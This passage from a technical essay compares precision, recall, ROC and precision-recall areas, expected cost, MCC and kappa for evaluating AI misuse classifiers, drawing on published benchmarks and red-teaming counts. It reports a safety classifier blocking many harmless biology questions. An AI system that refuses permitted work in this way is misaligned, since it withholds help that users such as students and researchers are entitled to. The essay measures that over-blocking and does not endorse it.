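Precision doesn't count the harmful requests that a classifier misses, so a developer can raise it by flagging only the most obvious cases. Suppose the developer in the million-request example raised the threshold until the classifier made 40 hits and 10 false alarms. Precision would rise from 8.7% to 80%, but misses would also rise, from 5 to 60.

Real classifiers show the same pattern. ShieldGemma had the highest precision of the 14 that Harsh and colleagues tested, at 82%, but missed 55% of the unsafe content. GPT-OSS Safeguard had a precision of 81% and missed 75%. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) compared seven small classifiers for screening prompts, and the one with the highest precision (96.3%) had the lowest recall (86.0%).

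Supporters of precision reply that nobody should report it without recall, as *TRACE* also advises. An auditor can go further by setting a minimum recall, such as 90%, and measuring precision at a threshold that meets it. The developer then cannot improve the figure by ignoring difficult cases. *ScopeJudge* applies this idea more loosely. It recommends two settings instead of the one with the highest F1. One keeps recall high at low cost, and the other raises recall as far as possible before precision collapses.

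*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) contains an extreme version of a minimum recall. It sets the threshold at the lowest score the classifier gives to any known harmful case, so recall on those cases is 100% by construction. The evaluation used only 100 harmful records, and a classifier that catches all of them could still miss about 3% of similar cases. The result is also little evidence about how well the classifier would catch new kinds of attack. A minimum recall is only as good as the recall estimate behind it, and recall takes far more work to estimate than precision.

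### Precision from one mix to another

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reject F1 because misuse is far more common in their benchmark than in the real world. Precision has the same weakness when it is measured on a test set enriched with misuse. Harsh and colleagues varied the toxicity score above which an item counted as unsafe, without changing the classifiers' flags. Qwen Guard's precision was 96.5% when 91% of the items were unsafe, but only 33.8% when 24% were.

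The usual reply is to report the prevalence next to the precision, which lets a reader convert from one mix to another with the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The results in *TWGuard* make a good example, because its authors trained their classifier in several ways. One version learned from data with a natural share of unsafe prompts, about 7%, and another from data that was half unsafe. They tested both on the same 665 prompts, of which 133 were unsafe:

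| Training data | Hits | False alarms | F1 | Precision on the test set | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% unsafe | 125 | 1 | 0.965 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% unsafe | 128 | 5 | 0.962 | 96.2% | 1.0% |

The last column is a projection. The version in the top row flags 94% of unsafe prompts and 1 in 532 safe prompts, so a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is unsafe by 500. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 20. The two versions have almost the same F1, but in traffic where unsafe prompts are rare, the version in the bottom row would give reviewers nearly five times as many flags for each unsafe prompt it caught.

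The conversion depends on whether the benign cases in the test set are as easy to classify as ordinary traffic, and on how many false alarms the estimate is based on. An auditor should check both. The 4.8% is based on a single false alarm, and two more would have cut it to 1.6%.

Instead of F1, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate below 10%, because a developer can review only so many false alarms. This avoids the problem of prevalence, but precision is still useful because a 10% limit can sound stricter than it is. Their cases are whole transcripts of AI agents at work. If one transcript in 10,000 were harmful, a classifier at the 10% limit would raise about 100,000 false alarms per million transcripts, and fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be right.

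### Precision-recall curves

All these figures are for a single threshold. A precision-recall curve covers every threshold, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Drawing a precision-recall curve requires a score, but many misuse classifiers only output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Chu and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to that word as the score. Their curves show that the version trained on the natural mix had higher precision than the balanced version at most levels of recall, so its advantage does not depend on one particular threshold.

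Researchers often summarize the precision-recall curve by the area under it, AUPRC, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The main alternative is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one. Many textbooks and guides recommend AUPRC when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the usual reason, that with so many negatives, many false positives can still give a low false positive rate.

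McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute that recommendation. With f for the false positive rate, q for the flag rate and π for prevalence, they show that

ROC area = 1 − average of f

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (f / q)

where both averages run over thresholds set at the scores of the harmful cases. Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the classifier flags very little. So the two areas differ mainly in which mistakes they emphasise, and imbalance alone is no reason to choose AUPRC.

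A small example makes the difference clear. A classifier ranks ten requests from most to least suspicious, and two of them are harmful:

| Ranks of the harmful requests | AUPRC | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 and 7 | 0.39 | 0.625 |

Moving a harmful request above one more harmless request improves the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it improves AUPRC a lot near the top and hardly at all near the bottom. GuardBench avoids AUPRC for a related reason. It found that the measure rewards precision too much at the expense of recall.

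McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious error and only the top of the ranking matters, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. They recommend the ROC area when misses are the more serious error, because missed cases have low scores. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers using a language model and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

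They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with higher prevalence. In simulations with one group at 5% positive and another at 1%, they repeatedly made whichever change to the ranking most improved AUPRC. This favoured the 5% group and, in the more realistic version, worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Choosing changes by ROC area improved the ranking in both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and clearer where prevalence differed more. The warning was about groups of people, but it may also apply to types of harm. A developer who chose a classifier by AUPRC on traffic that mixed common insults with very rare weapons requests could get one that had improved mostly at finding insults.

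Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers on datasets with 1, 9 or 99 negatives for every positive. Each classifier's ROC area stayed the same, while its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting a random classifier's AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect, because the size of the effect depends on the classifier. For people who care most about the top of the ranking, they suggest using only the part of the ROC area where the false positive rate is below a limit, such as 10%. The limit would have to be far lower for misuse traffic. The classifier in the million-request example has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so 99% of the range below a 10% limit would cover thresholds that raise more false alarms than it does now.

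The argument against AUPRC is persuasive for choosing between classifiers before anyone knows where they will run, but it is much weaker against the precision-recall curve itself. McDermott and colleagues accept that curves are useful for showing performance to the people who will deploy a model. Richardson and colleagues describe the precision-recall curve as an estimate for one specific dataset, which is what an auditor of a single service wants. Misses and false alarms are both serious problems for that service, so neither AUPRC nor AUROC matches its needs well. The auditor can instead find the minimum acceptable recall on the curve and read off the precision there.

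## The case for reporting error rates and costs instead

Anyone who sets a minimum recall has already decided, at least roughly, how many false alarms a miss is worth. Supporters of the third position want auditors to state that decision openly. They would report recall and the false positive rate at the threshold the developer uses, and combine the two only by assigning a cost to each kind of error.

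For the classifier in the million-request example, the report would be that it catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of benign ones. Neither figure depends on prevalence, as long as the harmful requests and the benign requests each stay similar in content.

That condition can fail. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and its safety classifier blocked 43 of them (36%). It blocked every high-school biology question but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small and was done at only one point in time, but it suggests that a school and an accounting firm could have very different false positive rates even if neither sent a harmful request.

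The threshold matters just as much. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested ShieldGemma and other safety classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts. ShieldGemma had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 30% of the harmful prompts.

### Putting a cost on each error

The expected cost per request is

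C = c_miss · π(1 − r) + c_alarm · (1 − π)f

Here c_miss is the cost of letting a harmful request through, and c_alarm is the cost of flagging a benign one. The formula multiplies each cost by the share of all requests on which the classifier makes that error. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that the purpose of tuning a classifier is usually to minimise this kind of total.

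Only the ratio of the two costs affects which classifier has the lower total cost, so an auditor can use the cost of one false alarm as the unit. Suppose a miss costs as much as *k* false alarms. Without a classifier, all 100 harmful requests in the example's million get through, and the total cost is 100*k*. If the developer blocks every flagged request, the 5 misses and 1,000 false alarms cost 5*k* + 1,000. Blocking therefore lowers the total cost if 95*k* is more than 1,000, or if a miss costs more than about 10.5 false alarms.

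The 10.5 is the same as the odds given earlier against a flagged request being harmful. Each correct block comes with about 10.5 wrong ones, so blocking is justified only if a miss is at least that many times as bad as a wrong block. Precision therefore still matters to the cost argument, because it determines the break-even point.

A similar calculation gives the best threshold. If a request has probability p of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of p · c_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_alarm. Blocking is cheaper when

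p > c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss)

If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states this rule as a theorem for calibrated models, whose scores match real frequencies, so that one in 100 of the requests that score 1% is harmful. A misuse classifier trained on data that is half harmful will not be calibrated for real traffic. In the example's traffic, a score of 50% would mean a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The developer has to correct the scores before applying the rule, or try different thresholds and pick the one whose errors do the least total harm.

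A threshold can pass the break-even point and still be worse than another threshold. At the stricter setting described earlier, the same classifier made 40 hits and 10 false alarms. Moving from there to the current setting adds 55 hits and 990 false alarms, or 18 false alarms for each extra hit. If a miss is as bad as 12 false alarms, the errors at the current setting are equivalent to 1,060 false alarms, compared with 1,200 with no classifier and 730 at the stricter setting.

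### Ferrer's case against MCC

Textbooks have taught expected cost for decades, but few machine learning papers use it. The main exception is speech research, where the US standards institute NIST uses it in regular tests of speaker verification. In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), Ferrer argues that expected cost should replace F1 and MCC for most, if not all, tasks where a system makes yes/no decisions. She makes the case again in *No Need for Ad-hoc Substitutes* (2025), and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) gives the same advice.

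One of her reasons is that the evaluator can choose the prevalence in the formula separately from the test data. This is especially relevant to misuse audits, because an auditor can measure recall and the false positive rate on an enriched test set, then put in the prevalence expected in real traffic.

Ferrer also divides the expected cost by that of the better of two trivial rules, flagging everything or flagging nothing. A result above 1 means the classifier does worse than a rule that doesn't look at the requests. In the running example, the result is 1.05 if a miss is weighted as heavily as 10 false alarms, and 0.15 if it is weighted as heavily as 100.

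Her criticism of MCC starts from its link to informedness, written out in terms of the two error rates:

MCC = √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))] × (1 − miss rate − false positive rate)

In Ferrer's interpretation, adding the two error rates with equal weight assumes that a miss is as costly as (1 − π)/π false alarms, or 9,999 in the running example. The square root then changes that weighting, because it depends on how often the classifier flags. This factor is smallest when the classifier flags half of all cases, and it grows as that share moves toward 0 or 100%.

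Ferrer shows the effect on 1,000 invented cases, of which 100 are positive:

| Misses | False alarms | Sum of the two error rates | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 225 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

All three classifiers are equally good if the two error rates matter equally, but the one that misses half of the positives has by far the highest MCC. Ferrer objects that making a particular decision more or less often is neither good nor bad in itself. She finds a different bias in F1. When classifiers have equal cost, F1 is higher for the one that flags more.

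Her objection is a little too strong for misuse classifiers, since every flag may take up a reviewer's time. But an auditor can add a term for each review to the cost formula, where readers can see it. MCC hides the trade-off, which also shifts from one classifier to another. In the running example, one more hit is worth about 22 false alarms at the current setting, but only about one and a half at the stricter setting. MCC is higher at the stricter setting, 0.57 compared with 0.29, although that setting misses 60 of the 100 harmful requests. The stricter setting has a lower total cost only if a miss is less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. For bioweapons requests, almost anyone would put that ratio far higher, so choosing by MCC would lead to the wrong threshold.

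### Advice from medicine

Medical statisticians have examined the same choice in detail. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assesses 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's risk. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the guidance in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

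They set two criteria for a measure. It should be "proper", meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best score on average, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the costs of errors. F1 is the only measure that fails both criteria. They call accuracy, balanced accuracy, informedness, the diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1 and MCC all "inadvisable", mainly because choosing a threshold implies a ratio of costs that these measures leave out. They also advise against the area under the precision-recall curve.

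Their main example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, ADNEX underestimated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities and kept the 10% threshold:

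| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| False positive rate | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by a weight, which is 1/9 here. It ranks models the same way as expected cost with the same weights. The percentages imply that the corrected model found 13 more cancers and recommended unnecessary surgery for about 105 more women. That is about eight unnecessary operations for each extra cancer found, just within the nine that the doctors accept, so net benefit rises slightly. MCC and kappa fall sharply, even though the decisions have improved by the doctors' own standard.

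Van Calster and colleagues would allow recall and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) to be reported together as descriptive measures, or precision together with the share of unflagged cases that are negative. The first pair is better for misuse traffic, where nearly all unflagged requests are harmless regardless of the classifier.

They also reject minimum recall requirements, because a rule such as "at least 90%" can lead to very different thresholds, and so to very different trade-offs between errors, depending on the prevalence and the false positive rate. The criticism is fair, but a minimum recall is practical because people can agree on it without agreeing on costs.

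The medical setting differs from misuse detection. Nearly half of the women had cancer, whereas harmful requests are rare. Many misuse classifiers also give only a label instead of a probability, and people who misuse AI may try to evade detection. The difference in prevalence probably matters least, because the argument concerns the costs of errors, which don't depend on how common the disease is.

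### How Anthropic reports its classifiers

Anthropic's reports on its Constitutional Classifiers come fairly close to the format that this third position calls for. These classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues give the share of production traffic that each system refuses beside the results of red-teaming, in which people are paid to try to get past the safeguards:

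| System | Refusals per million queries | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 730 | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| Single classifier reading request and answer together | 380 | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 360 | 569,000 | 5 | 28 |
| Production system | 500 | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the production system.

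The production system's refusal rate of 500 per million is the 0.05% mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That comparison is shaky because Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all queries refused. Anthropic's announcement of the original system also described the increase as not statistically significant. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third. The clearest gain is that the production system needs less computation.

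Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference hardly matters when almost every query is harmless. Even if every refusal were a mistake, the false positive rate would be only slightly above 0.05%. A developer can therefore calculate an upper bound on its false positive rate without labelling any requests.

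The red-teaming results are harder to interpret. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't imply a recall of 99.9995%, because the attempts are not a sample of real harmful requests, and one successful method could be used thousands of times. The counts are also small. At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if attempts are independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. So the table is only modest evidence that the production system is harder to break.

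In development tests that come closer to measuring recall, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and compared how often about 7,000 recorded attacks succeeded. About 1.4% succeeded against the best version of their lightweight first-stage classifier. Holding one error rate fixed and comparing the other requires no estimate of prevalence.

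### A ceiling on precision

Anthropic's figures don't include precision, but the flag rate limits how high it can be. The classifier can't catch more harmful requests than there are, so the share of requests that are both harmful and flagged, πr, is at most π. Dividing by the flag rate gives

P = πr / q ≤ π / q

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful (this is not Anthropic's estimate). A million requests would then include 10 harmful ones, and a classifier that flags 0.05% of requests would flag 500. Even if it caught all 10, its precision would be 10/500, or 2%. For half of the flags to be right, at least one request in 4,000 would have to be harmful.

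The ceiling is often close to the actual precision when recall is high. In the million-request example, the ceiling is 9.1% and the actual precision is 8.7%. If recall is low, precision could be far below the ceiling. An auditor can use the ceiling to check a developer's claims. For example, a flag rate of 0.05% and a precision of 60% can both be correct only if at least 0.03% of requests are harmful.

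### When nobody agrees on the costs

The obvious objection to expected cost is that nobody knows the cost of missing a request that could lead to catastrophe. Suppose that one in 10 million missed bioweapons requests leads to a disaster costing $100 billion, and that a false alarm costs $1. A miss then costs as much, on average, as 10,000 false alarms. If one in 100,000 leads to such a disaster, a miss costs as much as a million false alarms. Nobody can measure the probability of disaster well enough to choose between these estimates.

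The usual reply to disagreement about costs is to report results over a range of them. Doctors disagree too. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds for the ADNEX model from 5% to 40%, which means accepting up to 19 false positives per true positive at the lowest threshold and 1.5 at the highest. Across that whole range, the model had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one, so the doctors could agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost over only the plausible cost ratios, because standard scores that average over every possible ratio include many that no expert would accept.

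The table below does this for the million-request example, with costs measured in false alarms:

| Cost of one miss | Block nothing | Stricter setting | Current setting | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 610 | 1,050 | 999,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6,010 | 1,500 | 999,900 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,010 | 51,000 | 999,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 60,000,010 | 5,001,000 | 999,900 |

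The current setting is the best of the four if one miss is as bad as anywhere from 18 to about 200,000 false alarms. Someone who puts the figure at 100 can therefore agree on this setting with someone who puts it at 100,000. For the most dangerous requests, some estimates may exceed 200,000, and then reporting costs shows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. By this arithmetic, a developer who believed the highest estimate should shut the service down, or at least block far more requests on the dangerous topics.

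Developers already make such judgments, usually without numbers. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and accepted that its classifiers would block some benign uses. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what users would otherwise have. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended a system that sent about 5% of use to an older model, arguing that the realistic alternative was to give users the older model all the time.

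### Small rates and large counts

Supporters of precision can still object that a tiny false positive rate hides many mistakes. Printing the counts beside the rates addresses this, as in "500 refusals per million requests, of which at most 10 were justified if one request in 100,000 is harmful".

An overall count can hide which users the mistakes affect. A classifier could block nearly all school biology and still have a low average false positive rate, so an auditor should ask for rates by subject or type of user. The auditor should also ask what the developer counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the biology classifier is meant to block dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, as well as clearly harmful content. Blocking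 a vaccine researcher's legitimate dual-use question would therefore not count as a false positive, although the researcher would probably consider it a mistake.

Precision and expected cost identify the same classifier as best in one common situation, when a team can review only a fixed number of flags, say 200 a day. The reviewing cost is then the same for every classifier, so the best one is whichever puts the most harmful requests among those 200. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit then ranks classifiers in the same order as precision among the reviewed cases.

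## How each measure behaves as harmful requests become rare

When harmful requests become rarer and nothing else changes, precision falls, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same. MCC and kappa also fall, although researchers often recommend them for imbalanced data. Once harmful requests are very rare, precision and recall determine MCC and kappa almost completely.

### MCC and kappa in terms of prevalence

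The formula that links MCC to informedness already contains prevalence:

MCC = (r − f) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

Kappa can be written in the same terms. A share πr of all requests is both harmful and flagged, compared with πq if the flags were independent of the labels. Since q is πr + (1 − π)f, the difference is π(1 − π)(r − f). The classifier beats chance by the same amount on the benign requests it leaves alone, so its agreement beyond chance is twice that. The most it could have gained is the rate at which independent flags and labels would disagree, which is π(1 − q) + q(1 − π). So

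κ = 2π(1 − π)(r − f) / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

The table applies these formulas to the classifier in the million-request example, which has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, at four levels of prevalence:

| Harmful requests | Precision | F1 | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.087 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.287 |
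| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.030 |

Informedness is 0.949 in every row. The other measures all fall sharply as prevalence drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The turning point is a prevalence of about 1 in 950, where the classifier makes as many false alarms as hits. As prevalence falls further, nearly all flags become false alarms, so the flag rate levels off near 0.1%. Precision then falls in proportion to π, and MCC in proportion to √π. Between the last two rows, prevalence falls by a factor of 100, precision by 91 and MCC by just under 10.

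MCC can look more stable than precision as harmful requests become rare, but it falls more slowly only because it is approximately the square root of precision times recall. An auditor who knows the recall can therefore recover the approximate precision by squaring MCC and dividing by recall. For example, an MCC of 0.287 and a recall of 0.95 give a precision of about 0.087.

A fixed minimum score would therefore be a poor standard. If a regulator required an MCC of at least 0.5, this classifier would pass only for types of harm more common than about 1 request in 2,700. To pass at 1 in 1,000,000 with the same recall, it would have to raise fewer than three false alarms per million requests.

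### What remains of the chance correction

When harmful requests and flags are both rare, 1 − π and 1 − q are close to 1 and drop out of the formulas. Precision is πr/q, so π/q equals P/r, and the two measures become

MCC ≈ √(P·r) × (1 − f/r)

κ ≈ F1 × (1 − f/r)

When harmful requests are rare, the correction for chance reduces to the factor 1 − f/r. In the example, f/r is about 0.001, so the correction lowers each score by about 0.1%. It would be large only for a classifier that flags benign requests at nearly the same rate as harmful ones.

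*The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) formally proves the limit for MCC as true negatives grow without bound and the other three counts stay fixed. The motivation was object detection, in which a program marks objects in a picture and nobody can count all the places where it correctly marked nothing. Delgado and Tibau had already found the limits of both kappa and MCC for a classifier that makes only one kind of error.

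A formula in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) makes it easier to see why this happens. With s for the share of benign requests left unflagged and n for the share of unflagged requests that are benign,

MCC = √(P·r·s·n) − √[(1 − P)(1 − r)(1 − s)(1 − n)]

In the million-request example, s is 0.999 and n is 0.999995. The first square root is 0.287, almost exactly √(P·r), and the second is about 0.000015.

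This weakens Chicco and Jurman's central claim that only a high MCC guarantees high values of all four rates in the formula. When harm is rare, s and n are close to 1 for almost any usable classifier, so the guarantee matters only for precision and recall, and a high F1 guarantees those too. Chicco and Jurman also accept the Fowlkes–Mallows index, √(P·r), as an alternative when positive cases matter more. In misuse traffic, this index is practically equal to MCC.

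Unlike the false positive rate, MCC, precision and recall don't improve when a developer adds harmless requests that are easy to classify. Suppose a developer adds nine million requests for recipes to the million in the example, and the classifier flags none of them. The false positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, although the classifier is no better and reviewers have just as many flags to read. MCC stays at 0.287, and precision and recall don't change either. This is an argument against reporting the false positive rate on its own, but not a reason to prefer MCC to precision with recall.

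### High agreement with a low kappa

The classifier's accuracy rises from 97.5% to 99.9% between the top and bottom rows of the table, while its kappa falls from 0.949 to 0.0019. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to it in 1990. Two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa when one answer is so common that chance alone would produce most of the agreement.

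In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, expert reviewers checked health websites against a code of conduct. On one criterion they agreed 79.63% of the time, but kappa was −0.113, meaning they agreed less often than expected by chance. The researchers attributed the low kappa to one answer being much more common than the other, and concluded that kappa was the wrong statistic for that criterion.

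Kappa may deserve more credit. If two reviewers judged each site, these two figures together imply that they never agreed on a case of the rarer answer. Each gave that answer for about 10% of sites, but never for the same site. This matters to anyone who cares about the rarer answer, and it is not apparent from the 79.63% agreement alone. The misuse classifier's kappa of 0.159 likewise reflects a real problem, which is that about 1,000 of its 1,095 flags are wrong.

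The low values cause trouble when people attach fixed descriptions to them. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (Imani, Joudaki and colleagues, 2026) quotes a common scale on which a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect" and one from 0 to 0.20 is "slight". On that scale, the kappa of the classifier in the table would be "almost perfect" when 1 in 100 requests is harmful and "slight" when 1 in 10,000 is, even though the classifier treats each request the same way in both cases.

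### Classifiers that tie

The product P·r stays the same if precision and recall swap values, and so does F1. Two classifiers with opposite strengths can therefore tie on MCC, kappa and F1. For example, if 100 of a million requests are harmful, classifier A might make 10 hits and 1 false alarm, for a precision of 91% and a recall of 10%. Classifier B might make 90 hits and 810 false alarms, for a precision of 10% and a recall of 90%. Both would have an MCC of 0.30 and an F1 and kappa of 0.18.

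B stops 80 more harmful requests than A and flags 809 more benign ones, so B is better only if a miss is worse than about 10 false alarms.

Many other classifiers also have an MCC of 0.30 on this traffic:

| Hits | Misses | False alarms | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 50 | 228 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 70 | 30 | 474 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
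| 90 | 10 | 810 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Each of the five classifiers is best under some weighting of misses against false alarms. The one with 10 hits is best if a miss is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the one with 90 hits is best if a miss is more than about 17 times as bad. Kappa breaks the tie in favour of the classifier with 30 hits, because that classifier flags exactly as many requests as there are harmful ones. Matching totals are a reasonable thing to look for in two human raters who are supposed to agree, but they have no special value in a misuse classifier.

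### Choosing a threshold by MCC, kappa or F1

The analysis so far assumes a fixed classifier. A developer can also use one of these measures to set the classifier's threshold, and the choice of measure then affects how many harmful requests get through. Holzmann and Klar (2024) worked out what happens to such a threshold as the positive class becomes rare in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*.

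They express the threshold as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among positive cases than among negative ones. A score with a ratio of 20 turns up 20 times as often on harmful requests as on benign ones. Their theorem covers any measure that rises when recall rises and when the false positive rate falls. If a best classifier exists, and it neither flags everything nor flags nothing, it flags the cases whose likelihood ratio is above a cut-off δ*, where

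δ* = (gain in the measure per unit of specificity) / (gain in the measure per unit of recall)

Both gains are calculated at the best classifier. For informedness, the two gains are always equal, so the cut-off is 1 at any prevalence. For F1 and kappa, the cut-off grows without limit as positives become rarer. For MCC, it levels off, but often at a very high value.

They illustrate this with scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, one for positive and one for negative cases. The table shows the recall that remains when the developer picks the threshold with the highest MCC or F1. The figures for kappa are close to those for F1.

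| Share of cases that are positive | MCC, curves 2 standard deviations apart | F1, curves 2 apart | MCC, curves 4 apart | F1, curves 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 62% | 93% | 93% |
| 1% | 30% | 32% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 13% | 64% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 5% | 43% | 48% |

A classifier whose curves are four standard deviations apart is very good, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.998, but tuning it for MCC at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 would let more than half of the harmful requests through. MCC's cut-off eventually levels off, but this helps little. The cut-off stops rising at a ratio of about 110 when the curves are two standard deviations apart, and at about 178,000 when they are three apart.

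In a simulation with 100,000 cases, Holzmann and Klar reduced the share of positives from 30% to 1%. The flagging rule that maximized MCC became stricter, with the likelihood ratio needed for a flag rising from 1.7 to about 20 and recall falling from 77% to 32%. This effect is easy to overlook because the estimated probability needed for a flag fell from 0.43 to 0.17, which makes the rule look more lenient, but the probabilities themselves fell faster.

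They found the same pattern in records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom had fallen seriously behind on their payments. To make defaults rarer, they kept a random fifth of the defaulters and all the other borrowers, which reduced the share to 1.4%. These are the results for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees:

| Measure used to set the threshold | Recall at 6.7% | Recall at 1.4% | False positive rate at 1.4% |
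|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 54% | 25% | 1.9% |
| Kappa | 48% | 21% | 1.6% |
| F1 | 50% | 21% | 1.6% |
| Robust MCC | 67% | 62% | 10.1% |

The robust MCC in the bottom row is their proposed remedy. They add a constant d to the variance of the flags, q(1 − q), so that MCC no longer rewards a classifier so heavily for flagging very little:

Robust MCC = (r − f) × √[(d + π(1 − π)) / (d + q(1 − q))]

The adjusted MCC equals the ordinary MCC when d = 0 and approaches informedness as d grows. When positives are in the minority, its best cut-off cannot exceed (1 + 2d)/(2d), which is 6 for the value used in the table, d = 0.1. A similar adjustment makes kappa a weighted average of informedness and ordinary kappa, and adding a constant to the denominator of F1 limits its best cut-off too.

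When harmful requests are rare, however, false alarms barely change the robust MCC. With d = 0.1, the classifier in the million-request example scores 0.94. If it raised about 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, it would still score 0.90, although its precision would fall from 8.7% to 0.9% and its ordinary MCC from 0.29 to 0.09.

A deeper problem with the argument is that a higher cut-off is often the right response to rarity. Suppose a developer considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms. To minimise expected loss, the developer should flag a request when the odds that it is harmful are better than 1 to 100. That requires a likelihood ratio of about 1 if one request in 100 is harmful, about 100 if one in 10,000 is, and about 10,000 if one in 1,000,000 is. This cut-off also grows without limit, and faster than the cut-off for F1 or MCC. With curves two standard deviations apart and one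 request in a million harmful, the best cut-off is about 1,500 for F1 and about 110 for MCC, so a classifier tuned to either measure would flag too many requests for this developer.

Both flag far too little for a developer who considers a miss as bad as a million false alarms. The main problem with tuning a threshold by MCC, kappa or F1 is that the result depends on the formula and the shape of the scores, and not on anyone's view of the harm. The robust versions have the same problem. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a cap of 6 on the cut-off suits only someone who thinks a miss is at least as bad as about 1,700 false alarms. In the borrower example, switching from the ordinary to the robust MCC means flagging about 15 more good borrowers for each extra defaulter caught, which a bank might or might not accept.

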